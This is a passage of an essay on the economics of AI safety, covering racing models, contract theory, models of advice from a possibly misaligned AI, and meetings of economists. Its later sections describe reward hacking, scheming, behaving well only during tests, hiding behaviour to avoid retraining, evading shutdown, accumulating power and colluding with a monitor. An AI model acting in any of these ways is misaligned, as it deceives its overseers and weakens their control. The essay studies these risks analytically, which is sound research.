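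Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), adds the benefits of AI. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. Americans now value a year of life at about six years of consumption. How long it takes to reach ten depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should use AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, as many economists assume, society should use AI for 4.5 years in one standard case, which would raise consumption by 57% and carry a 4%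 chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, society should stop at once in both cases, though Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

He also considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. In the same standard case, society should accept up to a 4.9% risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would be 29%, because people with plenty value extra years of life more than extra consumption.

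Some of the omissions probably make Jones's limits too high. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute, and he leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds to his model the growth that would happen without AI, which weakens the case for accepting large risks.

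According to Jones, poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because extra consumption benefits them more. By that reasoning, wealthy founders and investors should be unusually cautious. They may still take too much risk and spend too little on safety, because they keep a large part of the profits but face only the same danger as everyone else.

Economists can publish work on this subject, despite the warning that papers on extreme outcomes are hard to place in journals. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges" for the profession. However, Jones was already well known, and a junior economist might have had more trouble.

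### A race that careful teams lose

Full liability would not be enough if a careful developer lost the market to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

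A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking less care over safety.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = µ/(*en*) in the model's equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, *s* is 0.75, so the winner causes a disaster 25% of the time.

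Neither team gains from a small change in its safety level. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.005. But it would have won half of the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of success is now 0.01 lower, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. Each team would prefer that both chose full safety, since each would still win half of the time without any risk of disaster. But neither can bring this about alone, because if one team chose full safety, the other would gain by choosing less.

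Now suppose each team learns its own capability. In this example, each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A weak team takes large risks because it will probably lose if it doesn't. The more capable team still wins, but its capability averages only 1.0, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.5. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win with a level just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to none. So the leader chooses 0.5. On average the lead is 0.5, and the overall chance of disaster is 52%. The formulas that Armstrong and his colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster for this example and two variations, all with µ = 1.5.

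| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows nothing plans for an average position. With more knowledge, a weak team sees that it has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader sees how close its rival is. In this model the teams are always safest when they know nothing, although knowing about rivals is not always worse than knowing only about oneself, as the middle column shows. Reducing enmity helps in every case, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

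The model has some obvious weaknesses. Nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real companies. In the model, teams choose only once and all safety work slows them down, but some safety work makes a real product more attractive. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because flattery made the product worse, and better alignment would have prevented the problem. The model also assumes a single winner, but a commercial race need not have one, since customers can switch to a later and better product.

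### When watching a rival helps

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion about information because the firms in their model can respond to each other. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

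One of their numerical cases helps explain the result. Safety advances at half the firms' full development speed. Developing at full speed adds 2 to a firm's profit growth rate and subtracts 1 from its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1. If both slow to half speed to keep pace with safety, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 and the firms avoid any disaster. Racing together is better for the firms than pacing together only if the risk of disaster, measured as a rate in the same units, is below 0.5. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up growth of 1 by slowing to half speed, so it slows down only if the risk is above 1.

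Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could end up either racing or pacing, and both would prefer to pace. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. A credible promise to pace might be all they need. Below 0.5, no promise would hold, because each firm would rather race for ever.

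Secrecy makes promises harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm puts them into products. A firm that breaks its promise can then build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators stationed inside the companies could shorten the delay, and they mention METR as an example.

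The two models disagree about transparency mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* move once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's progress and so deter it from speeding up. If the next breakthrough settles the whole race, *Racing to the Precipice* is the better guide, since there will be no later round in which to punish a firm that cheats. The effect of transparency also depends on what rivals learn. A firm is reassured to learn that a competitor has kept a promise to go slowly, but it may panic if it learns that the competitor is only a few weeks behind.

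People in laboratory experiments seem to behave at least partly as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits the Oxford model, in which weak teams gamble because they expect to lose. In each round of a related game, a company can develop safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps but increases the chance that it will lose its prize if it wins. The players do not know how many rounds the race will last. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing this game followed more extreme strategies than people did. We cannot learn much about a company's board from a game played for modest stakes, but the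 studies suggest that the fear of falling behind can make people careless without changing their general taste for risk.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

Most racing models have few players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players, and safety knowledge improves at a rate that neither can change. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three laboratories and combines the two halves of the problem. The model follows a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the value of all three.

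A month of delay gives safety researchers more time, but in Gan's model a laboratory accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a certain threshold. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the threshold would be 0.25% a month, the cost of getting their profits later. For a laboratory that races, the threshold is 8.3%. Later profits account for 0.25 points of that, and 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, as if λ were one-third. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the market to a rival.

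| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The advantage of arriving first and the laboratories' neglect of some of the danger they create make each other worse. If Gan removes the advantage of arriving first, 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, that advantage accounts for only 39% of the gap. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same benefit from hurrying.

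In Gan's model, a rule on safety spending alone would leave a high risk of catastrophe. Laboratories in the baseline devote 5% of their computing power to safety. When Gan makes them all devote 25%, they race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If they also kept to a common speed, it would be 4%. A regulator who raised λ for each developer separately could run into the same problem, because safer systems make it less dangerous to hurry.

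Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published every finding immediately, because then nobody could get ahead. Sharing findings is a different kind of openness from letting rivals know how strong a laboratory is. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

The numbers are illustrations, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use half of their computing power for research and then chose the strength of competition to produce that result, so competition was bound to look important. No strength of competition produces the assumed race if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or if the danger at full speed is below about 12%.

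The common rule in the model is also not the best policy for society, because it maximises the laboratories' joint profits, as a cartel would, and leaves out the benefit to people of getting AI sooner. Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from delay. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a delay of 51 months would cause extra deaths equal to about 2% of the population. That is a large loss, but small next to a fall of 69 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. If the danger at full speed were 1% instead of 75%, the same delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the danger completely. Whether laboratories should slow down therefore depends on the size of the risk, which none of these models estimates.

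### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the Oxford model, in which a leader that knows its rivals' strength takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

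The match is some evidence for the models, but it is a single case. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as finding the old promise too vague to apply. People at AI companies also know the theory of racing well, so it may have shaped the new policy or just provided a respectable justification for it. An economist would want to compare the company's behavior with a large lead and with a small one before concluding that the lead made the difference.

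Five months later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh describe it as an appeal to the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. The signers asked for something that would bind everyone, which is what people in a race should want. In Gan's model, slowing down one laboratory alone achieves much less than applying the same rule to all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

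But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and employees do not control their companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development, and the heads of several rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, supported him. Economists cannot use the models to tell a chief executive who fears a catastrophe from one who would like competitors to slow down, since both would welcome a common rule. Critics of government intervention suspect a third motive, protecting the leading companies from newcomers.

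On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each laboratory still gains as much from arriving early. If the signatories shift computing power away from capability research over the next year without being required to, the competition between them must be weaker than he assumed.

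## Does contract theory apply to an AI system that may not share its user's aims?

Models of racing treat an AI system as a hazard that a laboratory can reduce by spending more on safety or by slowing down. They leave out what happens when the system's aims differ from its user's. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest, starts from such a difference. But the agents it usually studies are employees, suppliers and managers, who already have aims of their own, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training.

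### A reward is a contract with gaps

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that scores what the system does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compare this function to a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Their paper is a small example of the collaboration that a workshop would try to encourage.

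A complete contract would state what the agent gets for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, so real agreements are *incomplete contracts*, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. For example, if a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, the agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. The rewards used to train AI systems have gaps too. When OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, the system learned to circle around a few targets that earned points and never finished the race.

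Gaps in contracts and in AI reward functions have similar causes. People can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. A court cannot enforce a term that depends on something nobody can verify, and an engineer cannot reward a quality that no known technique can teach. Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and a developer may likewise release a system and revise its rewards later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

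Economists have an answer for one common case, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, can work better than strong incentives in such cases. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal raised the same problem, because users can like a response that is bad for them. According to the theory, developers should give such a signal less weight than its accuracy as a measure of satisfaction would justify. How much less depends on how easily a model can raise its ratings without helping anyone, and engineers are better placed than economists to find that out.

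Another remedy is to "sell the firm" to the agent, who pays the principal a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so he bears the consequences of all his actions. For an AI system, this would mean a reward based on wider results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might also depend on advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. Google's software once labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all those measures. A broader reward is harder to game but also harder to learn from, because one tag among millions has almost no visible effect on revenue.

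Human contracts also work because people fill the gaps themselves. Suppose someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. She knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult outside norms as the worker does. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

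Today's language models have learned a lot about such norms from text, but a model can know a norm and still break it, as o3 did when it cheated in ways it could recognise as unwanted. The worker in the example also has something to lose by breaking a norm.

### Why a fixed share is hard to beat

The employer at least knows roughly what the worker can do, but an AI system may find options that nobody has thought of. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who faces this problem. She sees the agent's output but not his action. She knows some of the actions he could take, with their costs and likely outputs, but he may have others, and she has no idea how likely they are. So she judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to. Both care only about their expected money, and she can never pay him less than zero.

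A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of output. Carroll proved that no other single contract gives the principal a better guarantee. Suppose the agent's one known action produces an output of 100 and costs him 25 in effort. If he gets half of the output, he earns 50 − 25 = 25. He will choose a different action only if it also earns him at least 25 after effort, so his half of the output must be at least 25. The principal gets the other half, so she also gets at least 25, whatever he does.

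If the agent's share is α, the known action gives the agent 100α − 25. The principal's guarantee is that amount times (1 − α)/α, which is largest when α is one half, as the table shows.

| Agent's share | Agent's gain from the known action | Principal's income if he takes it | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |

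A principal who was sure that the agent had no other options would pay him 25 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise, and keep 75. But the agent would gain nothing from working, so if he could do nothing at no cost, he might as well, and her guarantee would be zero. A larger bonus can also fail. Suppose she pays him 50 for any output of 80 or more. The known action then gives him 25 after his cost. But if he also has a costless trick that produces 80 slightly more than half of the time and nothing otherwise, the trick gives him a little more than 25, because the bonus pays as much for 80 as for 100. She then gets 30 about half of the time, or 15 on average.

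Economists had long wondered why real contracts are so often linear when textbook models predict more complicated ones. Holmström and Milgrom suspected in 1987 that the reason was robustness, and Carroll's theorem is a precise version of that idea.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that the principal can do even better by drawing the agent's share at random before she offers it. A hidden action that barely tempts him at 50% may not tempt him at 60%, so no single hidden action is the worst for her at every share. The gain can be arbitrarily large, even though every contract she might draw is linear. But the advantage disappears if the hidden actions can change after the draw. This could be a serious limitation with an AI system that looks for new actions once it knows how its work will be scored.

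### The action that the contract does not guard against

Suppose the agent in the first example has another option, which costs him nothing. It produces a measured output of 60 but carries a 1% chance of damage of 10,000, which the measure leaves out. With a half share, he earns 30 from the new option and only 25 from the known action, so he chooses the new one. The principal keeps 30, but her expected loss from the damage is 100. On average she is 70 worse off than if she had hired nobody, although her contract was supposed to guarantee her 25.

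A share above 62.5% would have led him to prefer the known action, but she could not know that. If the hidden action's measured output were more than 75, he would prefer the hidden action even with a 100% share.

Measuring the damage would not solve the problem by itself. If the principal pays the agent half of the true output but never less than zero, he still earns 30 in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 29.7, which is more than 25. Like the judgment-proof firm, he has too little to lose. The work produces only 100, but to deter him the principal would have to add a payment of at least 470 that he forfeits if the damage occurs.

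UK AISI points out in its research agenda that Carroll's result assumes the agent can take no action, such as corporate sabotage, that would severely harm the principal. It argues that nobody should assume this about an AI agent, and poses an open problem of finding the best mechanism when the principal must weigh a lower probability of harm against a less useful system.

Let *q* be the probability that the hidden action exists. With a half share, the principal expects 50(1 − *q*) − 70*q*, or 50 − 120*q*. Suppose she could instead restrict the job so that the hidden action is impossible, but the known action then produces only 80. Her half would be 40 for certain, so she should restrict the job if *q* is above about 8%. If the possible damage were 100,000, she should restrict it if *q* were above about 0.01%.

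The real problem is much harder because she doesn't know *q*, how large the damage could be, or which restrictions would rule out actions she hasn't imagined. Carroll dealt with ignorance by planning for the worst case. That advice is useless here, because if nothing limits the possible damage, the safest policy is never to hire anyone. A useful theory would need an approach between known probabilities and the worst case, and nobody seems to have found one that fits AI.

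The agenda also covers time horizons and differences in intelligence. An agent that cares about the future has a reason to acquire power now, because power will help it later with almost any aim. Training an AI system to care only about immediate results might reduce this danger, but it would also make the system worse at long projects. Economists usually assume that the principal is at least as clever as the agent. UK AISI suggests studying cases in which the principal reasons much less well than the agent, as a human supervising a highly capable system might.

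AI systems also raise other questions because they can do things that people cannot. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a handbook chapter for economists, describes agents that can read each other's source code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. But if programs play for them and can read each other's code, a program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray". If both players submit that program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. Reading each other's code could help AI systems keep agreements, but it could also help a system collude with the one that is supposed to monitor it.

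### Taking advice from a system that may be lying

The problem is more manageable when the AI system only gives advice and a person decides what to do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which patients should have a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each patient who needs the treatment and gets it, and loses 1 for each patient who gets it needlessly. The AI system aims either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and the designer chooses how much it may know about the patients.

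Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients need the treatment. The designer shows the AI system a characteristic that 40 of them have and 60 lack, but the designer doesn't know how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the 40 who have it are exactly the patients who need treatment, the system says so, and the designer gains 40. In the worst case, those 40 are still the ones who need treatment, but the system reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the lie is consistent with the number of patients the designer knows need treatment. The designer treats all 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60.

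The designer can limit the damage by revealing less. If the characteristic picks out slightly fewer than 20 patients, the system cannot persuade the designer to treat the others, because even if all 40 patients who need treatment were among those slightly more than 80, they would be less than half of the group. The system can only influence the treatment of the small group, so the designer gains or loses at most about 20. The table gives results per 100 patients and follows from the formulas in Fudenberg and Liang's paper.

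| What the AI system learns | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the group of 40 | +40 | −60 | below one-third |
| Who is in a group of just under 20 | +20 | −20 | between one-third and one-half |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above one-half |

Fudenberg and Liang generally advise the designer to reveal characteristics that single out small groups with a high need for treatment, and to leave everyone else in one large group. This advice assumes that the AI system's report must agree with reliable past data, here the figure of 40 in 100. If nobody could check the report against such data, the system could persuade the designer to treat the large group, and the worst case in the middle row would be −40. The method therefore suits established treatments better than new ones. The best and worst cases also assume that the characteristic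 is perfectly informative, and few characteristics are.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how a person should use advice after receiving it. In their model, the adviser tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The user has some information of her own and wants the best result she can guarantee, whatever a misaligned adviser says. Dworczak and Smolin plan for the worst because the user can't rule out any particular kind of misalignment, not because they assume a misaligned AI system is hostile.

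The user's best policy is to accept the AI adviser's report at face value if it falls within a certain range, called the trust region. If the report falls outside that range, she should treat it as if it were at the nearest edge. She then combines it with her own information as usual. She should not share that information with the adviser, because a misaligned one could use it against her.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The adviser's true estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the user has no information of her own, and her loss grows with the square of her error. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives the following ranges.

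| Chance that the adviser is truthful | Reports to accept at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none (ignore the adviser) |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if the adviser is truthful nine times out of ten, the user should treat a report of 99% as 76%, because a misaligned adviser does the most harm by giving extreme reports that point the wrong way. About four in five reports above 76% come from a truthful adviser, and the right estimate in those cases averages 88%. The rest come from a misaligned adviser, and the right estimate in those cases averages 25%, which brings the overall average to 76%.

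Advice can be useful at much lower levels of trust if the question has more possible answers. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers and the adviser knows the right one. He tells the truth 20% of the time and otherwise names a wrong answer at random. The answer he names then has a 20% chance of being right, against about 9% for each of the others. A misaligned adviser can make his advice worthless only if he is truthful no more than 10% of the time. With two answers, the threshold is 50%, because an adviser who always lied would be as informative as one who never did. But if the user has only two possible actions and no information of her own, she can be sure of a benefit only if the adviser is truthful more than half the time, regardless of the number of answers.

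Nobody knows how to measure the probability that these models take as given. A developer might estimate it from tests, but a system that recognised the tests could behave well only during them. Fudenberg and Liang describe a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) in which the AI system has no memory of earlier tasks and can't tell a test from a real job, so a misaligned system must either behave well all the time or eventually reveal that it is misaligned. The method works only if the tests look exactly like real work.

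Real systems are also unlikely to be either perfectly helpful or as harmful as possible. The model that flattered users in April 2025, for example, was neither. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* lists this partial alignment as an open question. It also lists repeated use, which would give a misaligned system a chance to build trust before abusing it.

### Training is not pay

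All of this treats an AI system as an agent with aims that its principal has to work around. An employer who pays a salesman commission gives him a reason to sell but doesn't change what he wants. Reinforcement learning uses the reward only to adjust the model's internal settings, and the system receives no payment. The trained model may pursue high scores, what its designers intended, or something else that happened to go with high scores in training. The calculation in which the agent prefers 30 to 25 applies only to a system that pursues its score.

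The difference also changes the calculation in Carroll's model. The principal offers the agent only half the output because she loses whatever she pays. A developer gives up almost nothing by rewarding a system in training, so she could give it full credit for its output. In the example, the known action would then be worth 75 to the agent and the hidden action only 60, so it would choose the known one. But it would still choose a hidden action with a measured output of 80. For an AI system, the size of the share therefore matters less than what the measure leaves out.

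Hadfield and Koh warn economists against simply replacing "human" with "AI" in existing models. Some research suggests that language models lack stable preferences, and developers cannot be sure what a system is trying to achieve. In one example they give, a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code also began to give bad advice on unrelated subjects, and suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. Giving an engineer a bonus for careless programming would be unlikely to have that effect. Hadfield and Koh admit that findings about current models may not apply to future ones, so they concentrate on differences between humans and AI that don't depend on the details of a system's design.

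Agency models may also be of little use for understanding catastrophes. Most of them assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, whereas many stories about AI accidents depend on an action that nobody foresaw. An economist can add such an action to the model, but then the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption. The example has this problem. Its hidden action wins because its measured output is 60, a number chosen to make it win, so the example is not evidence of how common such actions are.

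Most agency models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, but an AI system that could avoid being shut down might be able to ignore a penalty too. These models measure agency rent, which is what the agent gains at the principal's expense while doing the job. An AI system could earn only modest rents for years and then use the money or influence it had accumulated to do great harm, which a model of the job would not include.

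These are good reasons not to use agency theory to estimate the probability of a disaster. But a model such as Dworczak and Smolin's can still help people decide what to do about a given probability. Carroll starts by assuming that the principal doesn't know all of the agent's options, so his approach at least addresses the right problem, even if his solution fails when the possible harm is unlimited.

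The objection about training is weaker than it first appears, because developers have to decide what to train for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that an AI system and its designer should in principle share a goal, since the designer sets it, but she can only set the reward she manages to specify. If that reward differs from what people want, the system can score well at their expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic", and the boat that never finished its race is an example. A "strongly strategic" system would also resist changes to its reward. A system that expects its developers to retrain it may hide behaviour that would lead them to do so, which brings back the problem of hidden information.

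Economists can also study cases in which the principal chooses the agent's aims. They have long known that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who cares less about reaching a deal. Hadfield and Koh suggest a game in which people first choose the preferences of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain. If everyone chooses a stubborn agent, many deals that would have benefited both sides will fail. This problem could be worse with AI because training gives people much more freedom over their agents' aims than hiring does.

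The contract analogy fits users better than it fits developers. A company that rents access to a language model usually cannot change what the model learned in its original training, so, like an employer, it has to work with the aims the system already has. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make a similar case for systems in which one AI model divides a job among several others and combines their work. The supervising model cannot see everything the others have read, cannot interpret their internal settings, and often cannot see the reasoning behind their answers. If the other models' aims also differ from its own, it faces a principal-agent problem. Rauba and colleagues treat scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, as an example of this problem and argue that economists already have names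 and remedies for much of what safety researchers have recently described.

Their evidence that models have conflicting aims comes largely from simulations, such as ones in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. Their main example of a remedy also shows how much may not carry over to AI. An employer cannot see how hard a gold miner works. If she pays him a fixed wage, he shirks, and her expected profit is $1,000. If she pays him $100 only when he finds gold, he works hard, and her expected profit rises to about $1,433. It isn't clear what could replace the $100 for a language model, although extra computing time or further work might if the model valued them. Economic mechanisms also include rules about what an agent may do and which reports the principal will accept, and these don't require the agent to want any payment the principal can offer. Fudenberg and Liang's designer,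 for example, uses no payments.

Researchers can test whether language models respond to incentives as agents in the theory do. In the example with a costless hidden action, the agent should switch to the known action once its share of output passes 62.5%. An experimenter could give a model that choice in a simulated business, vary the share its instructions promise, and see whether it switches near 62.5%. A promised share might have as little effect as the instruction not to cheat once had on o3, and Carroll's theory would apply poorly to a model that ignored the share.

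## Where do economists who study AI already meet, and how much of it concerns alignment?

An economist who tested whether a language model responds to a promised share of output would want an audience that understood both the contract and the model. Between September 2025 and July 2026, she could have tried at least six meetings, though her paper would have been unusual at most of them. Economists ran some of these meetings mainly for one another, while others brought economists and computer scientists together.

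A paper counts here as work on alignment if its main subject is an AI system that may not do what its developer or user intends, a developer's reasons to spend more or less on safety, or a race between developers. Work on AI's effects on wages, prices or copyright doesn't count, nor does work that uses language models in place of human subjects. Papers are classified by title, except where the paper itself makes its subject clear.

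### The economists' own meetings

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation to which many leading American economists belong, has held conferences on the economics of AI since 2017. Its meetings are mostly invitation-only. On 18 and 19 September 2025 it held a workshop at Stanford on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek organised it, and NBER lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as the workshop's funders.

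Each paper had 50 minutes, about twice as long as a paper at WEIS in 2026. The author spoke for 20 minutes, a discussant who had read the paper beforehand responded for ten, and the audience had the remaining 20. This format is good for improving papers, but it leaves time for only a few.

NBER links nine papers to the workshop. Their titles cover work and growth, how well American workers could adapt to losing their jobs, taxation, research and development, the measurement of AI, and the quality of public information. None of the nine meets the rule. "The Coasean Singularity?", whose subtitle concerns market design with AI agents, comes closest because an agent that shops for someone could serve another party's interests, but its main subject seems to be the markets.

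The workshop led to a book of sixteen studies, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its publisher says it covers labour displacement, concentrated power and, last in the list, "possible existential risks to humanity". If all nine linked papers are in the book, at most seven of the sixteen studies can meet the rule. The mention of existential risk suggests that at least one does.

The same three economists published a research agenda in the month of the workshop that gives safety a larger place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges", beside such subjects as growth, how income is shared and who gets to make decisions. If each of the workshop's nine papers had been equally likely to fall under any of these challenges, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that none was on safety. So the workshop is weak evidence that economists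 avoid the subject, though it does show that an agenda with safety on it doesn't guarantee papers on safety. The agenda has since appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, so both professions have had a chance to read it.

### A joint meeting at Cornell

The Econometric Society, an international society for mathematical and statistical economics, invited economists and computer scientists to meet at Cornell University on 16 and 17 June 2026. Anyone could submit a paper, either to a track for economists, which included finance, marketing and management, or to one for computer scientists, which included operations research (Joachims, 2025, *The 2026 ESIF Economics and AI+ML Meeting*). The organisers preferred complete papers but accepted drafts of more than five pages if they had results, whereas the first WEIS required only one or two pages. Francesca Molinari,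 an economist, and Éva Tardos, a computer scientist, chaired the programme committee. The six keynote speakers included Annie Liang, who wrote *Friend or Foe* with Drew Fudenberg.

One session had alignment in its title, *Algorithmic Monoculture, Strategic AI Behavior, and Alignment* (2026), and two of its four papers meet the rule. The session's abstracts are numbered as high as 470, which suggests that the society received several hundred submissions.

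Yurong Chen and three colleagues studied a common method of training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of sample answers, and training moves the model towards the preferred answers while keeping it close to a reference version. Chen's group showed that samples suited to the question give stronger guarantees that the model will rank answers correctly, while a skewed choice of samples can make it concentrate too heavily on a few answers. Developers often repeat the process, using the trained model to produce the next round of samples. The group proved that with some settings the model then either never stabilizes or loses most of the variety in its answers, and they identified settings that keep it stable. Experiments on real preference data supported the theory.

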